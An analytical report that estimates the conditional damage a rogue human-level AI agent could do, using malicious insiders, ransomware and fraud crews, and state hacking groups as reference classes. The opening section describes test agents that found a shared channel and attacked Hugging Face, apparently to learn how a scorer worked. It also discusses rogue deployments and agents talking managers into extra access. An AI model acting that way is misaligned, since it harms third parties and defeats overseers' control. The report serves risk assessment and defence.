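# Insider threats and cybercrime groups as reference classes for rogue human-level AI agents

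## What is being compared, and what makes a fair comparison?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards ends its operators did not authorise, and that no person controls. Companies now give AI systems logins, email accounts and the means to run code, so it matters how much damage such an agent could do before somebody stopped it. There is very little direct experience of rogue agents, but people have misused computer networks for decades, and police forces, insurers and researchers have kept records of the damage. The most useful records cover three groups: employees who turn against their employer, criminal groups that extort or defraud people over the internet, and hacking teams that work for states. These records can support an estimate of conditional damage, meaning the damage to expect if an agent does go rogue, which is a separate question from how likely that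 is.

The nearest thing so far to a real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared channel for messages, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Nobody had authorised the attack, which meets half of the definition. The other half is less clear, because the agents still ran within OpenAI's test and the activity died down after many of their runs ended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a separate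 term, "rogue deployment", for a set of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR judges that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time of that report, though not highly robust ones.

A human-level agent is about as good at the relevant work as a competent professional. If a company let it test its network's defences for a few weeks, the agent would find roughly what one hired security tester would find. The definition covers only skill, and leaves open how fast the agent works, how many copies of it run and what each copy costs.

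On the human side, a malicious insider is a person who deliberately misuses access that an organisation gave them. The archetype in *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is a spy in a government organisation who secretly works for a hostile state. A ransomware crew is a criminal group that locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment. One attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, in 2021. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled and well-funded hacking group, usually state-backed, that stays in a target's network for a long time. The standard example is the SolarWinds hack, in which a Russian state group slipped malicious code into updates of a US company's software and spent months inside government networks before anyone noticed in December 2020.

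### Three classes, three numbers

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate an unknown quantity in a new case. An insurer uses one when it prices a young driver's policy from the accidents of other young drivers. But the driver may also live in the country and own a small car, and country drivers and small-car owners have their own accident rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says that the same event can be classified in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually raise the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in some population. Hájek argues that rival views have versions of it too, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. So an estimator can't avoid the problem by asking experts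 for their judgement instead of counting cases.

An average loss, like a probability, depends on the reference class chosen. Suppose a firm installs an agent in its accounts department with a valid login and the right to approve payments. If the agent starts diverting money, it looks like a corrupt employee. If it copies itself to rented servers and demands money from other firms, it looks like a member of a ransomware crew. If a hundred copies hide in a defence supplier's network for a year, the nearest human equivalent is a state hacking team. The agent's skill is the same in each case, but each class gives a different average loss because the human records reflect access, money and aims as well as skill. Narrowing the class does not help, since the one that fits best, AI agents that have gone rogue, has almost no members. The workable approach is to take a figure from each class, find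 out which features explain the differences, and ask which of those features the agent would share.

Since 2023, writers making this comparison have chosen a reference class to suit their purpose. Early work counted the hours of skilled labour in a state-backed hacking campaign to establish what kind of AI system could carry one out and how overseers might catch it. In 2024, METR used the earnings of online fraudsters to assess whether an agent that copies itself could pay for its own computing power. Writers on autonomous hacking agents have since used the organised crime group as their threshold for a serious threat. The insider comparison came from personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of staff. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary, Martin and Mercer complained that most people in that field were not thinking about AI and most AI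 experts were not thinking about insiders. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) wrote *Global Cybercrime Damages* to give AI companies a baseline for deciding how much extra cybercrime is too much. Few of these writers set out to estimate the harm from a single rogue agent, so their numbers need reworking before they can be used for that purpose.

### How often, and how bad

Lukosiute and colleagues split the yearly cost of cybercrime in a way that helps here. For each type of crime *k* they take the average cost of an incident (*c*), the number of potential victims (*N*) and the rate at which those victims suffer the crime (*r*), and add up over all types:

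$$D=\sum_k c_k \, N_k \, r_k$$

The rate of insider incidents depends partly on debts, grudges, recruitment by foreign intelligence services and the fear of prison, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a language model. Employees also tend to turn against their employers one at a time. Agents that run on the same model share the same training, so whatever causes one to go rogue may cause many others to do the same.

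The Hugging Face attack shows how little a rate of misbehaviour would mean. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that, through an oversight, had no solution, so a better set of tasks might have produced a much lower rate. Agents in the same position also behaved differently. The forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one that recognised the plan as malicious and stayed out of it. Nobody could apply such a rate to another model in another job, let alone derive one from the conduct of bank clerks.

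The severity of an incident depends far more on the victim than the frequency of incidents does. A hospital that cannot open its patient records suffers the same disruption whether a person or an AI agent locked them. Human records can therefore be trusted on severity but not on frequency, though only up to a point, because the attacker's aims also affect the damage. A ransomware group that wants to be paid has some interest in the victim's recovery, while an agent with other aims might have none. The unit of counting also differs between groups. An insider case usually involves one person, a ransomware attack several, and a state campaign may involve hundreds of people and many victims. The single incident at Hugging Face involved 700 agents. Anyone comparing damage "per agent" with a human figure first has to establish whether the human figure is per person, per operation or per year.

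### Whose loss?

Three measures of a crime should be kept separate: the money the attacker gains, the direct victim's losses, and the indirect losses to everyone else. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, shows how widely these can differ with the example of a thief who steals copper wire from a railway's signalling system. The thief may earn a little cash, but the repair costs tens of thousands and thousands of passengers are delayed. The paper was written in response to a request from the UK Ministry of Defence and draws on what was known at the start of 2012. It found that criminals' revenue is in practice well below what their victims lose, and even further below the total when indirect losses are included.

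Cybercrime studies define direct losses differently. Anderson and colleagues count any loss or damage the victim feels, including the hours spent resetting accounts. Lukosiute and colleagues define a direct cost as money that passes from victim to criminal, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues call criminal revenue. Lukosiute and colleagues put clean-up under "response" and lost business under "indirect", and leave indirect costs out of their total because they are so hard to measure. A manufacturer that refuses to pay a ransom and shuts its factory for a month therefore has a huge direct loss under the first definition and none under the second. For a rogue agent, it makes most sense to count everything the attacked organisation bears, including stoppages, as the victim's loss, and whatever falls on its customers, its suppliers and the public as knock-on loss.

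The attacker's gain is the easiest of the three to observe, especially when payments are made in traceable cryptocurrency, but it is the worst measure of harm. An agent with no use for money could gain nothing and still do great damage. The gain matters mainly because it limits what an agent could buy for itself.

Spending on defence can far exceed the other costs of attacks, but it is a cost of having attackers in general and should not be counted as damage done by a single agent. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide. Even if only a third of that spending is attributed to the network, society spent over $120 for every dollar the owners earned. But most of the money would have been spent on filters without this network, and one more attacker,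 human or not, adds little to the total.

### A few cases carry most of the total

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, which means that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In the database behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million, and 0.17% (about one in 600) exceed $1 billion. The mean loss is around 160 times the median, and at least 90% of losses fall below the mean. A lot of confusion about cyber risk comes from mistaking the average cost of incidents for the cost of a typical incident, or the reverse.

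When a distribution has a heavy enough tail, its average is not very informative. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) found that the chance of a data breach losing at least *V* personal identities falls off as 1/*V*<sup>*b*</sup>, with *b* about 0.7. Breaches ten times as large are therefore only about five times as rare (10<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 5), so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the total as the step below it. Whenever *b* is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite. Real losses are finite, but their average keeps jumping as the records grow longer and larger cases turn up.

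*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found tails of this kind in money losses too, using a commercial data set covering 2008 to 2020. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, one of France's two national police forces, and concluded instead that the expected loss is finite. The results may differ partly because the data sets cover different victims. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that event databases capture incidents that made the news or had to be disclosed by law, which are not typical of what small businesses suffer. The mean may well be finite for victims in general and still be nearly useless for large companies, where an agent with wide access is more likely to be deployed. A single "expected damage" figure for such an agent is suspect unless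 it is reported with the median and an extreme case.

### The cases nobody counted

Most victims of cybercrime never report it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, but a former head of the centre said that the complaints it received for 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of US victims. Lukosiute and colleagues collect similar estimates of around 14% from the UK's National Crime Agency and 10% to 18% for businesses. They estimate worldwide losses by multiplying the FBI's figure by 3.8, the ratio of world to US economic output, and then correcting for underreporting. The result is about $630 billion a year if one victim in ten reports, and about $70 billion if nine in ten do. Surveys that ask a large random sample of people about their experience avoid part of this problem. Such surveys established that about half of all property crime now happens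 online, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 sequel to the study by Anderson and colleagues.

For conditional damage, the number of missing cases matters less than their kind. If the unreported cases were like the reported ones, the average loss per case would be the same however many were missing. They probably differ, and the direction of the bias depends on the group. People who lose a lot have more reason to complain, so the missing frauds are likely to be small ones and the recorded average too high. With spies and state teams, the missing cases are likely to be the work of the most skilful, and a secret stolen unnoticed adds nothing to the recorded losses. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that most APTs persist for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state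 attacks they knew of had never become public. Martin and Mercer make the same point about insiders, saying that organisations treat a lack of evidence of a threat as evidence that there is none.

### RAND's scale of attackers

A 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft introduced a single scale for comparing such different kinds of attackers. The scale ranks operations by the people, time and money behind them, in five operational capacity levels from OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

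| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-backed groups |
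| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets don't include resources the attackers already have. An OC3 group starts with major attack infrastructure, and an OC4 group can also rely on its state to provide legal cover and intercept communications. A hundred copies of a human-level agent would match an OC4 group in headcount but, at least at first, would have neither the infrastructure nor the state support.

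OC3 includes both insiders and crime syndicates. An insider usually has far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but makes up for it with access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. Sharing a level does not imply that they do equal damage, so anyone using a loss figure for OC3 has to know which of the two it came from. A lone human-level agent outside the organisation is roughly an OC2 attacker, equivalent to one capable professional, but the same agent with a trusted post inside counts as OC3, even if its skill is unchanged.

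### A checklist for a fair match

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and hold that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Trust here means that the organisation gives someone access to its data, money or systems, and the insider exploits that access. They draw on human case histories for five features on which insiders differ (the first five in the table), and suggest three more that matter when AI systems are involved. They meant the list as an aid to defence, but it works just as well for checking a human case before including its losses in an estimate for a rogue agent.

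| Feature | What it covers | Check on the human case |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether the harm was deliberate | Leave out carelessness and honest mistakes |
| External influence | Whether an outsider directed or coerced the insider | Keep spies apart from people who acted alone |
| Covertness | How well the insider hid | Note how long the harm ran before discovery |
| Timing | Whether the propensity arose before or after joining | Note how much trust the person had built up |
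| Access | What the insider could reach legitimately | Compare permissions, not job titles |
| Vulnerability | Openness to manipulation | Ask whether others could have turned or tricked the attacker |
| Physicality | Ability to act on physical objects | Leave out violence and sabotage by hand |
| Accountability | Exposure to legal penalties | Ask whether fear of punishment cut the harm short |

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the features overlap (hiding implies some deception, and deception implies some intent), and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy. The list does not specify how much weight an estimator should give each item.

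External influence probably changes the numbers most. According to Martin and Mercer, the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power. A rogue agent, by definition, has no such handler. A foreign intelligence service chooses a spy's target, supplies the tools and finds a use for what the spy steals. Unless the agent can do all this for itself, the famous spies are a poor match for it, and an average that includes them will be too high.

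Access has the opposite effect. Organisations deploy AI systems to process large volumes of data quickly, so an agent will tend to have access to more than the person who previously held the same post. Employees accumulate permissions as they change jobs because nobody cancels the old ones, and an agent could gain more by telling a manager that it needs them to finish its work. The fair comparison for an agent in the accounts department may therefore be a systems administrator rather than a bookkeeper.

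Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend anything in the human sense, and locate the "intent" in a system's design, in its instructions, or in behaviour that nobody designed. Estimating damage does not require settling whether agents have intentions. It only requires separating agents that steadily pursue a harmful course, and adjust when something blocks them, from agents that blunder into harm once. Persistent agents resemble malicious insiders, while those that blunder resemble careless ones, whose cases are common in insider statistics and would distort the comparison.

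AI systems' limited ability to act physically is the only difference that excludes whole categories of human-caused damage from the comparison. Most AI systems cannot yet carry a device out of a building or damage a pump with a wrench. They can send commands to the pump's control system, so the comparison still includes industrial sabotage through software. Martin and Mercer expect robots and drones to narrow the remaining gap.

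## How much damage do malicious insiders do?

Most published figures for insider damage combine employees who steal, employees who send a file to the wrong address, and outsiders who log in with a stolen password. A rogue agent in a trusted position resembles the employees who steal, who are a minority of the cases in most surveys. Court cases, breach records and a survey of company spending can each be used to separate malicious insiders from the other two groups, though each source has gaps.

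### Where the figures come from

The largest collection of court cases against insiders belongs to CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It began in 2001 with case files from the US Secret Service and had grown to more than 3,000 incidents by 2021, according to the seventh edition of the group's handbook (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). A case qualifies if it is public and a court has convicted the insider or found them liable. An earlier edition, the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Software Engineering Institute, 2018), analyses 1,154 malicious cases, all from the United States, and excludes workplace violence, accidents and espionage involving classified information.

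Relying on court cases makes the facts dependable, but it leaves out every insider who wasn't caught and most of those whose employers dismissed them quietly. Losses in the remaining cases vary widely. Gardner and colleagues sort 1,179 of these cases into four bands: under $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and above $1 million. Each band holds between 15% and 38% of the cases, so the median loss is between $10,000 and $1 million, and at least 15% of cases exceed $1 million.

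Like a rogue agent, most of these insiders had no handler. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), 683 of about 1,100 insiders had no known accomplice, and outsiders had recruited or induced only 14%.

Breach records give a better idea of how common malice is. Verizon, the US telecoms company, collects incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, mostly by mistake. Errors caused 1,750 breaches, and 766 came from "privilege misuse", in which people use legitimate access in ways their employer forbids.

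Even misuse is mostly not malicious. Convenience was the motive in 60% of those cases, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Financial gain was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. Excluding the convenience cases leaves roughly 300 breaches, a little over 1% of the total.

That share is probably too low. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached an unauthorised person, so an insider who wipes a server or diverts a payment may not be counted. The share also changes for reasons unrelated to insiders' behaviour. Privilege misuse fell from 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 3% in the 2026 edition, and Verizon attributes some of the change to differences in who contributes data and how well they detect insiders. More attacks from outsiders would also shrink the insiders' share.

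The most quoted source on costs is *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a US research firm. It draws on interviews with 8,750 security and IT staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. The average cost was $19.5 million per organisation per year, but malicious insiders accounted for only a quarter of that.

| Cause | Incidents per organisation per year | Cost per incident | Cost per year |
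|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employees | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insiders | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Outsiders with stolen logins | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The $4.7 million is the yearly total for malicious incidents, as Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* makes clear and as multiplying the cost per incident by the number of incidents per year confirms. Ponemon's own summary at one point mistakenly gives it as the cost of a single incident.

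According to these figures, a malicious insider costs a company almost exactly as much as a careless one. This is plausible as a measure of the response to an incident, but implausible as a measure of the harm. The Ponemon Institute adds up spending on monitoring, investigation, containment and repair, plus downtime and lost revenue. A security team does much the same work whether somebody leaked a file on purpose or by accident. The survey's sponsor, DTEX, sells software for managing insider risk, so it has an interest in high estimates.

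IBM's 2025 study of data breaches put the cost of a malicious insider incident at $4.92 million (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026), almost seven times Ponemon's figure. Much of the gap probably arises because IBM counts confirmed data breaches, while Ponemon's average covers anything that diminished a company's data, networks or systems, including many small events. For an agent that misbehaves in an ordinary office job, the two surveys suggest a cost of between $700,000 and $5 million, though much of that is the cost of cleaning up.

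### Fraud, stolen secrets and sabotage

The kind of harm affects both the size of the loss and how long it stays hidden, and fraud unfolds slowly. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined insider fraud in the US financial sector for CERT, and PR Newswire's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* summarises its findings from 80 cases. On average, the insiders had been in the job for more than five years before they began to steal, and their employers then took nearly three years to notice. The average loss was at least $382,000, or roughly $11,000 for each month of the fraud. Managers and accountants did the most damage and went undetected for longer.

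An insider can steal secrets in an afternoon, and the employer may not find out until a competitor releases a suspiciously similar product. In the cases that Gardner and colleagues describe, insiders most often took data out by email, on removable drives or on paper. Many insiders take the data with them when they change jobs, and Verizon reports that reviewing the recent activity of people who resign has caught numerous breaches.

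The loss from stolen secrets depends on who receives them, so an average would not mean much. In 2011 an engineer at an Austrian subsidiary of American Superconductor, which made control systems for wind turbines, passed the company's source code to its largest customer, the Chinese turbine manufacturer Sinovel. Sinovel could then run its turbines without paying for the software, whereas a thief with no turbines would have found the code nearly worthless. The US Justice Department said that American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs.

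Sabotage is usually obvious once it takes effect, but some is harder to spot because insiders alter critical data more often than they delete it, and a wrong figure in a database can go unnoticed for a long time. A 2005 Secret Service and CERT study of 49 cases found losses ranging from $500 to tens of millions of dollars. Grievance plays a larger part in sabotage than in other insider crime. Only 51 of the insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's analysis showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of them committed sabotage.

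### Four extreme cases

A few cases account for most of the money lost, so an estimate of the damage depends heavily on what made the worst cases so bad. The possible causes are the insider's skill, the access their job gave them, how long they went undetected, and how much harm a single action from their position could trigger.

Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, copied the agency's collection of hacking tools in April 2016. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. Internal reviewers could not establish how much he had taken and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Prosecutors put the cost to the agency at hundreds of millions of dollars. The tools had taken years to build, and many lost their value once potential targets could read about them.

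Schulte was a capable programmer, and after managers took away some of his administrator privileges over a dispute at work, he used his knowledge of the system to regain access that his employer thought it had removed. The review also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had not kept its most sensitive tools in separate compartments. Schulte's skill got him back in, but the size of the loss came from how much he could then reach and from his choice to give it to a publisher.

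A long-serving spy can do much of the damage within months, so the harm depends on more than time undetected. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994 and received about $2.5 million. The Soviet Union executed at least ten of the people he exposed. Much of the worst damage came from one delivery in June 1985, when Ames handed over the names of most of the important Soviet citizens then working for US intelligence. He knew the names because he worked in counterintelligence on Soviet operations. If the CIA had caught him that autumn, it would have protected many later secrets but saved few of those lives.

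Ames was also careless. He drank heavily and paid cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, was more careful, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that he had escaped detection mainly because the FBI's internal security was poor.

Nick Leeson's unauthorised trades destroyed Barings, a British merchant bank. He falsified records for about three years to hide his losses. He needed no hacking skills because he ran both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled its trades, so nobody else checked the figures. In January 1995 an earthquake in Kobe moved the markets against his latest positions, and by the time the bank discovered his losses, they had grown to more than £800 million ($1.3 billion). Barings collapsed three days later, as McCallum recounts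 in an essay comparing rogue traders with AI agents.

Leeson's losses stood at about £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million a year later and £827 million by the end of February 1995, so three quarters of the damage came in the last two months. They grew this fast because traders deal in contracts worth far more than the cash they put down, and Leeson kept doubling his bets. Jérôme Kerviel's trades at the French bank Société Générale followed a similar course. When the bank discovered them in January 2008, he had built up positions of about €50 billion, more than the bank was worth, and closing them lost it €4.9 billion.

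The administrator who sabotaged a network did much less damage than the traders, though his attack took more technical skill. In March 2002 a logic bomb, malicious code set to go off at a chosen time, deleted 10 billion files from more than 1,300 servers at a financial company. Repairs and file recovery cost about $3 million, according to the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* (2004). The company was UBS PaineWebber, and a jury later convicted Roger Duronio, a systems administrator who had quit over a disappointing bonus. Duronio had also bet that the parent company's share price would fall, but it did not.

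The $3 million excludes the business that brokers lost while their systems were down, a figure the company never made public. Still, the company could restore most of what Duronio destroyed. The Internet Security Alliance's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) describes a logic bomb that hit a much smaller business harder, causing $10 million in losses and eighty layoffs at a defence contractor. The details match a 1996 attack on Omega Engineering, a maker of industrial instruments, where the backup tapes had disappeared along with the programs. The harm an administrator can do depends more on whether they can reach the backups than on how many machines they can reach.

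### Hired under a false name

Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn against their employer after joining, and that fewer arrive with hostile plans. North Korea makes money from the second kind. Its IT workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and send most of their pay to the state. Verizon estimates that they have used about 15,000 stolen identities. Each worker typically uses three to five at a time, which suggests a workforce in the low thousands, though Verizon warns that the figure is very uncertain.

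Nobody knows exactly how many companies have hired North Koreans by accident, since companies do not have to disclose it. The security company CrowdStrike said in August 2025 that it knew of more than 320 companies infiltrated in the previous twelve months. According to the Justice Department, an American named Christina Chapman helped workers who got jobs at 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. In 2024, a United Nations panel reported an estimate that the whole scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

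The damage to each employer is usually small. In another case, involving more than 100 companies, the Justice Department put the cost of legal fees and network repairs at about $3 million, or about $30,000 per company. Verizon found that the vast majority of the activity was aimed at collecting wages, and it could not confirm industry reports that the workers help North Korea's state hackers get into their employers' systems. Some employers were surprised to learn that some of their best new recruits were impostors.

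A few workers have instead used the same kind of access to steal from their employers. Prosecutors say that one group hired by two cryptocurrency businesses stole more than $900,000 from them in early 2022. The jobs gave the group's members access to funds worth more to them than years of wages. Usually, though, a worker gains more by keeping the job than by robbing the employer and losing it, which is one reason years of hostile infiltration have produced so few disasters.

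The scheme also shows that an insider may now need little skill. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers relied on its AI model Claude to pass technical interviews and do their jobs. They seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. CrowdStrike found workers using AI to write job applications and disguise their faces in video interviews.

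Even with AI, the North Korean workers still need people in the target country. Employers post laptops to a home address, so local accomplices run "laptop farms", homes where they keep company computers that the workers control from abroad. Chapman kept more than 90 in her home in Arizona. Other helpers lend their identities or bank accounts. Police can find these people far more easily than they can reach a programmer in North Korea, and one arrest can expose hundreds of false employees. An AI agent seeking a job under a false identity would need similar help wherever an employer requires a real address or a face-to-face check. An agent deployed by the company would not need this help, because it already has a login.

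### Does damage follow access or skill?

The cases suggest that damage is more closely related to access than to skill, if access includes everything an employer lets someone reach, move or commit without another person's agreement. Duronio could delete files on more than a thousand servers, but Leeson had far more access by this definition because he could commit his bank to contracts it could not afford to honour.

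Larger sets of cases show the same pattern. Most insiders in the 2004 study of banking and finance had minimal technical skills, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004). In the later fraud study, managers and accountants did the most damage, and they differ from clerks in their authority over money and records.

A serious problem with this evidence is that CERT's cases are ones that employers detected and mostly took to court, as the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) points out. If skilled insiders escape detection, the collection will consist mostly of clumsy ones, and skill will appear to matter less than it does. This problem is much worse for stolen secrets than for large frauds and trading losses, because a bank eventually notices that hundreds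 of millions are missing. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft only because WikiLeaks published the stolen material, and a more discreet thief might still be unknown.

Schulte's case also shows that an insider's access can grow. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, and skill is one way to do it. A technically gifted agent in a junior post could therefore do as much damage as a senior one if the employer's internal barriers are weak, as they often are. In 16% of the organisations in one data set that Verizon analysed, an attacker starting from an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. Skill matters most where an agent can use it to gain access in this way, so an agent that already has an administrator's permissions needs it less.

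Access limits how much damage an insider can do, but the actual damage also depends on the insider's aims. The North Korean workers are the best evidence of this, since many of them have developers' permissions but most cause their employers only modest losses. Time also matters, though less predictably. In the Ponemon Institute's survey, organisations that took more than 90 days to contain incidents spent about 50% more per year than those that took less than 30. Leeson's losses quadrupled in two months, but Ames needed only one delivery to do serious damage.

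The damage an AI agent could do therefore depends first on what it can do before a person or an independent system has to approve. An agent with a clerk's permissions is comparable to the ordinary fraud cases, where losses run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. One with an administrator's permissions is comparable to the logic bomb cases, where losses are a few million dollars if the backups survive and much more if they do not. Losses in the hundreds of millions or billions require a position that few people hold, such as one with authority to trade on a bank's account or access to an entire archive of secrets. McCallum expects companies in a hurry to deploy agents to give them more leeway than they need, in many industries besides banking. That would increase the damage agents could do without making them more capable.

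Ames needed the KGB to act on the names he supplied, and the engineer in Austria needed a turbine manufacturer that wanted the code. Destroying a database or running up trading losses doesn't require a buyer, so Duronio and Leeson are the closer precedents for a rogue AI agent.

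## How much damage do ransomware and fraud crews do?

A criminal crew has to break into each victim's network or win each victim's trust, and then turn that access or trust into money, whereas an employee who turns against an employer already has a login. A rogue agent outside the organisations it attacks would have to do the same work as a crew, so the crews' records are a better guide to what it could do than insider cases are. Those records mostly show income, and estimating damage from it requires knowing how many people earned the money and how much harm they did for each dollar.

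### The 2025 totals

Victims pay nearly all ransoms in Bitcoin, and every Bitcoin transaction is public, so once investigators know that an address belongs to a crew, they can add up what it has received. Chainalysis, a company that specialises in this tracing, counted about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). Over the same period, the number of victims that crews claimed to have hit rose by 50%. About 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share on record, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

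The total will probably grow, because Chainalysis keeps identifying addresses after it publishes. Its estimate for 2024 has risen from $813 million to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts what victims report, records just over a million complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year. Fraud accounts for 85% of the losses. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, a lawyer or a manager and persuades someone to send a payment to the wrong account. The averages in the table are the FBI's losses divided by its complaints.

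| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32.3 million | $8,950 |

Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency scams in which the criminal spends weeks or months befriending the victim. Ransomware gets more attention than these crimes but brings in much less money. It also brings in less than North Korea's state hackers, who took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*).

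### Why the FBI finds so little ransomware

Chainalysis's ransomware total is 25 times the FBI's. Geography explains only a small part of the gap. Chainalysis covers the whole world and the FBI covers mostly the United States, but crews attack the United States more than any other country. The FBI calls its own figure "artificially low" because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims also don't report a loss amount, and the figure excludes victims who went directly to an FBI field office.

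The missing business losses can't explain the gap, because Chainalysis leaves them out too. A third count helps narrow down the cause. US financial institutions report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found 1,476 ransomware incidents in 2024, with payments of about $734 million. According to the security news site SC Media, the FBI received 3,156 ransomware complaints that year, with losses of just over $12 million.

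The FBI received reports of about twice as many attacks as the Treasury but recorded about a sixtieth of the money. The Treasury's total includes attempted payments and is probably somewhat too high, but nowhere near sixty times too high. Either victims who paid large ransoms left the amount blank, or they reported to a field office instead, or most complaints came from small victims who paid little or nothing. The FBI's average of $8,950 is therefore useless as a measure of how bad a ransomware attack is. Its email fraud figures are probably much more accurate, because a victim who quickly reports the exact transfer has a chance of getting the money back.

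Surveys of cybercrime losses have a different weakness, because one false answer can greatly inflate the total. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, showed this in 2011. If 1,000 people answer and the researchers scale the result up to a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who wrongly claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no other answer can cancel the exaggeration. Florêncio and Herley found signs that one or two answers supplied most of the total in some published estimates.

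Yes-or-no survey questions are safer, since one wrong answer barely changes a percentage. Even so, SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 54% of ransomware victims paid, nearly double Chainalysis's 28%. Crews publish victims' names partly to put pressure on those who haven't paid, so a company that pays within days may never be listed, which would make Chainalysis's traced rate too low. But the case files of investigators and negotiators are closer to Chainalysis's figure than to the survey's. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that 69% of victims refused to pay, and a payment rate below 21% in the cases that the security firm GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026.

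### What one attack earns

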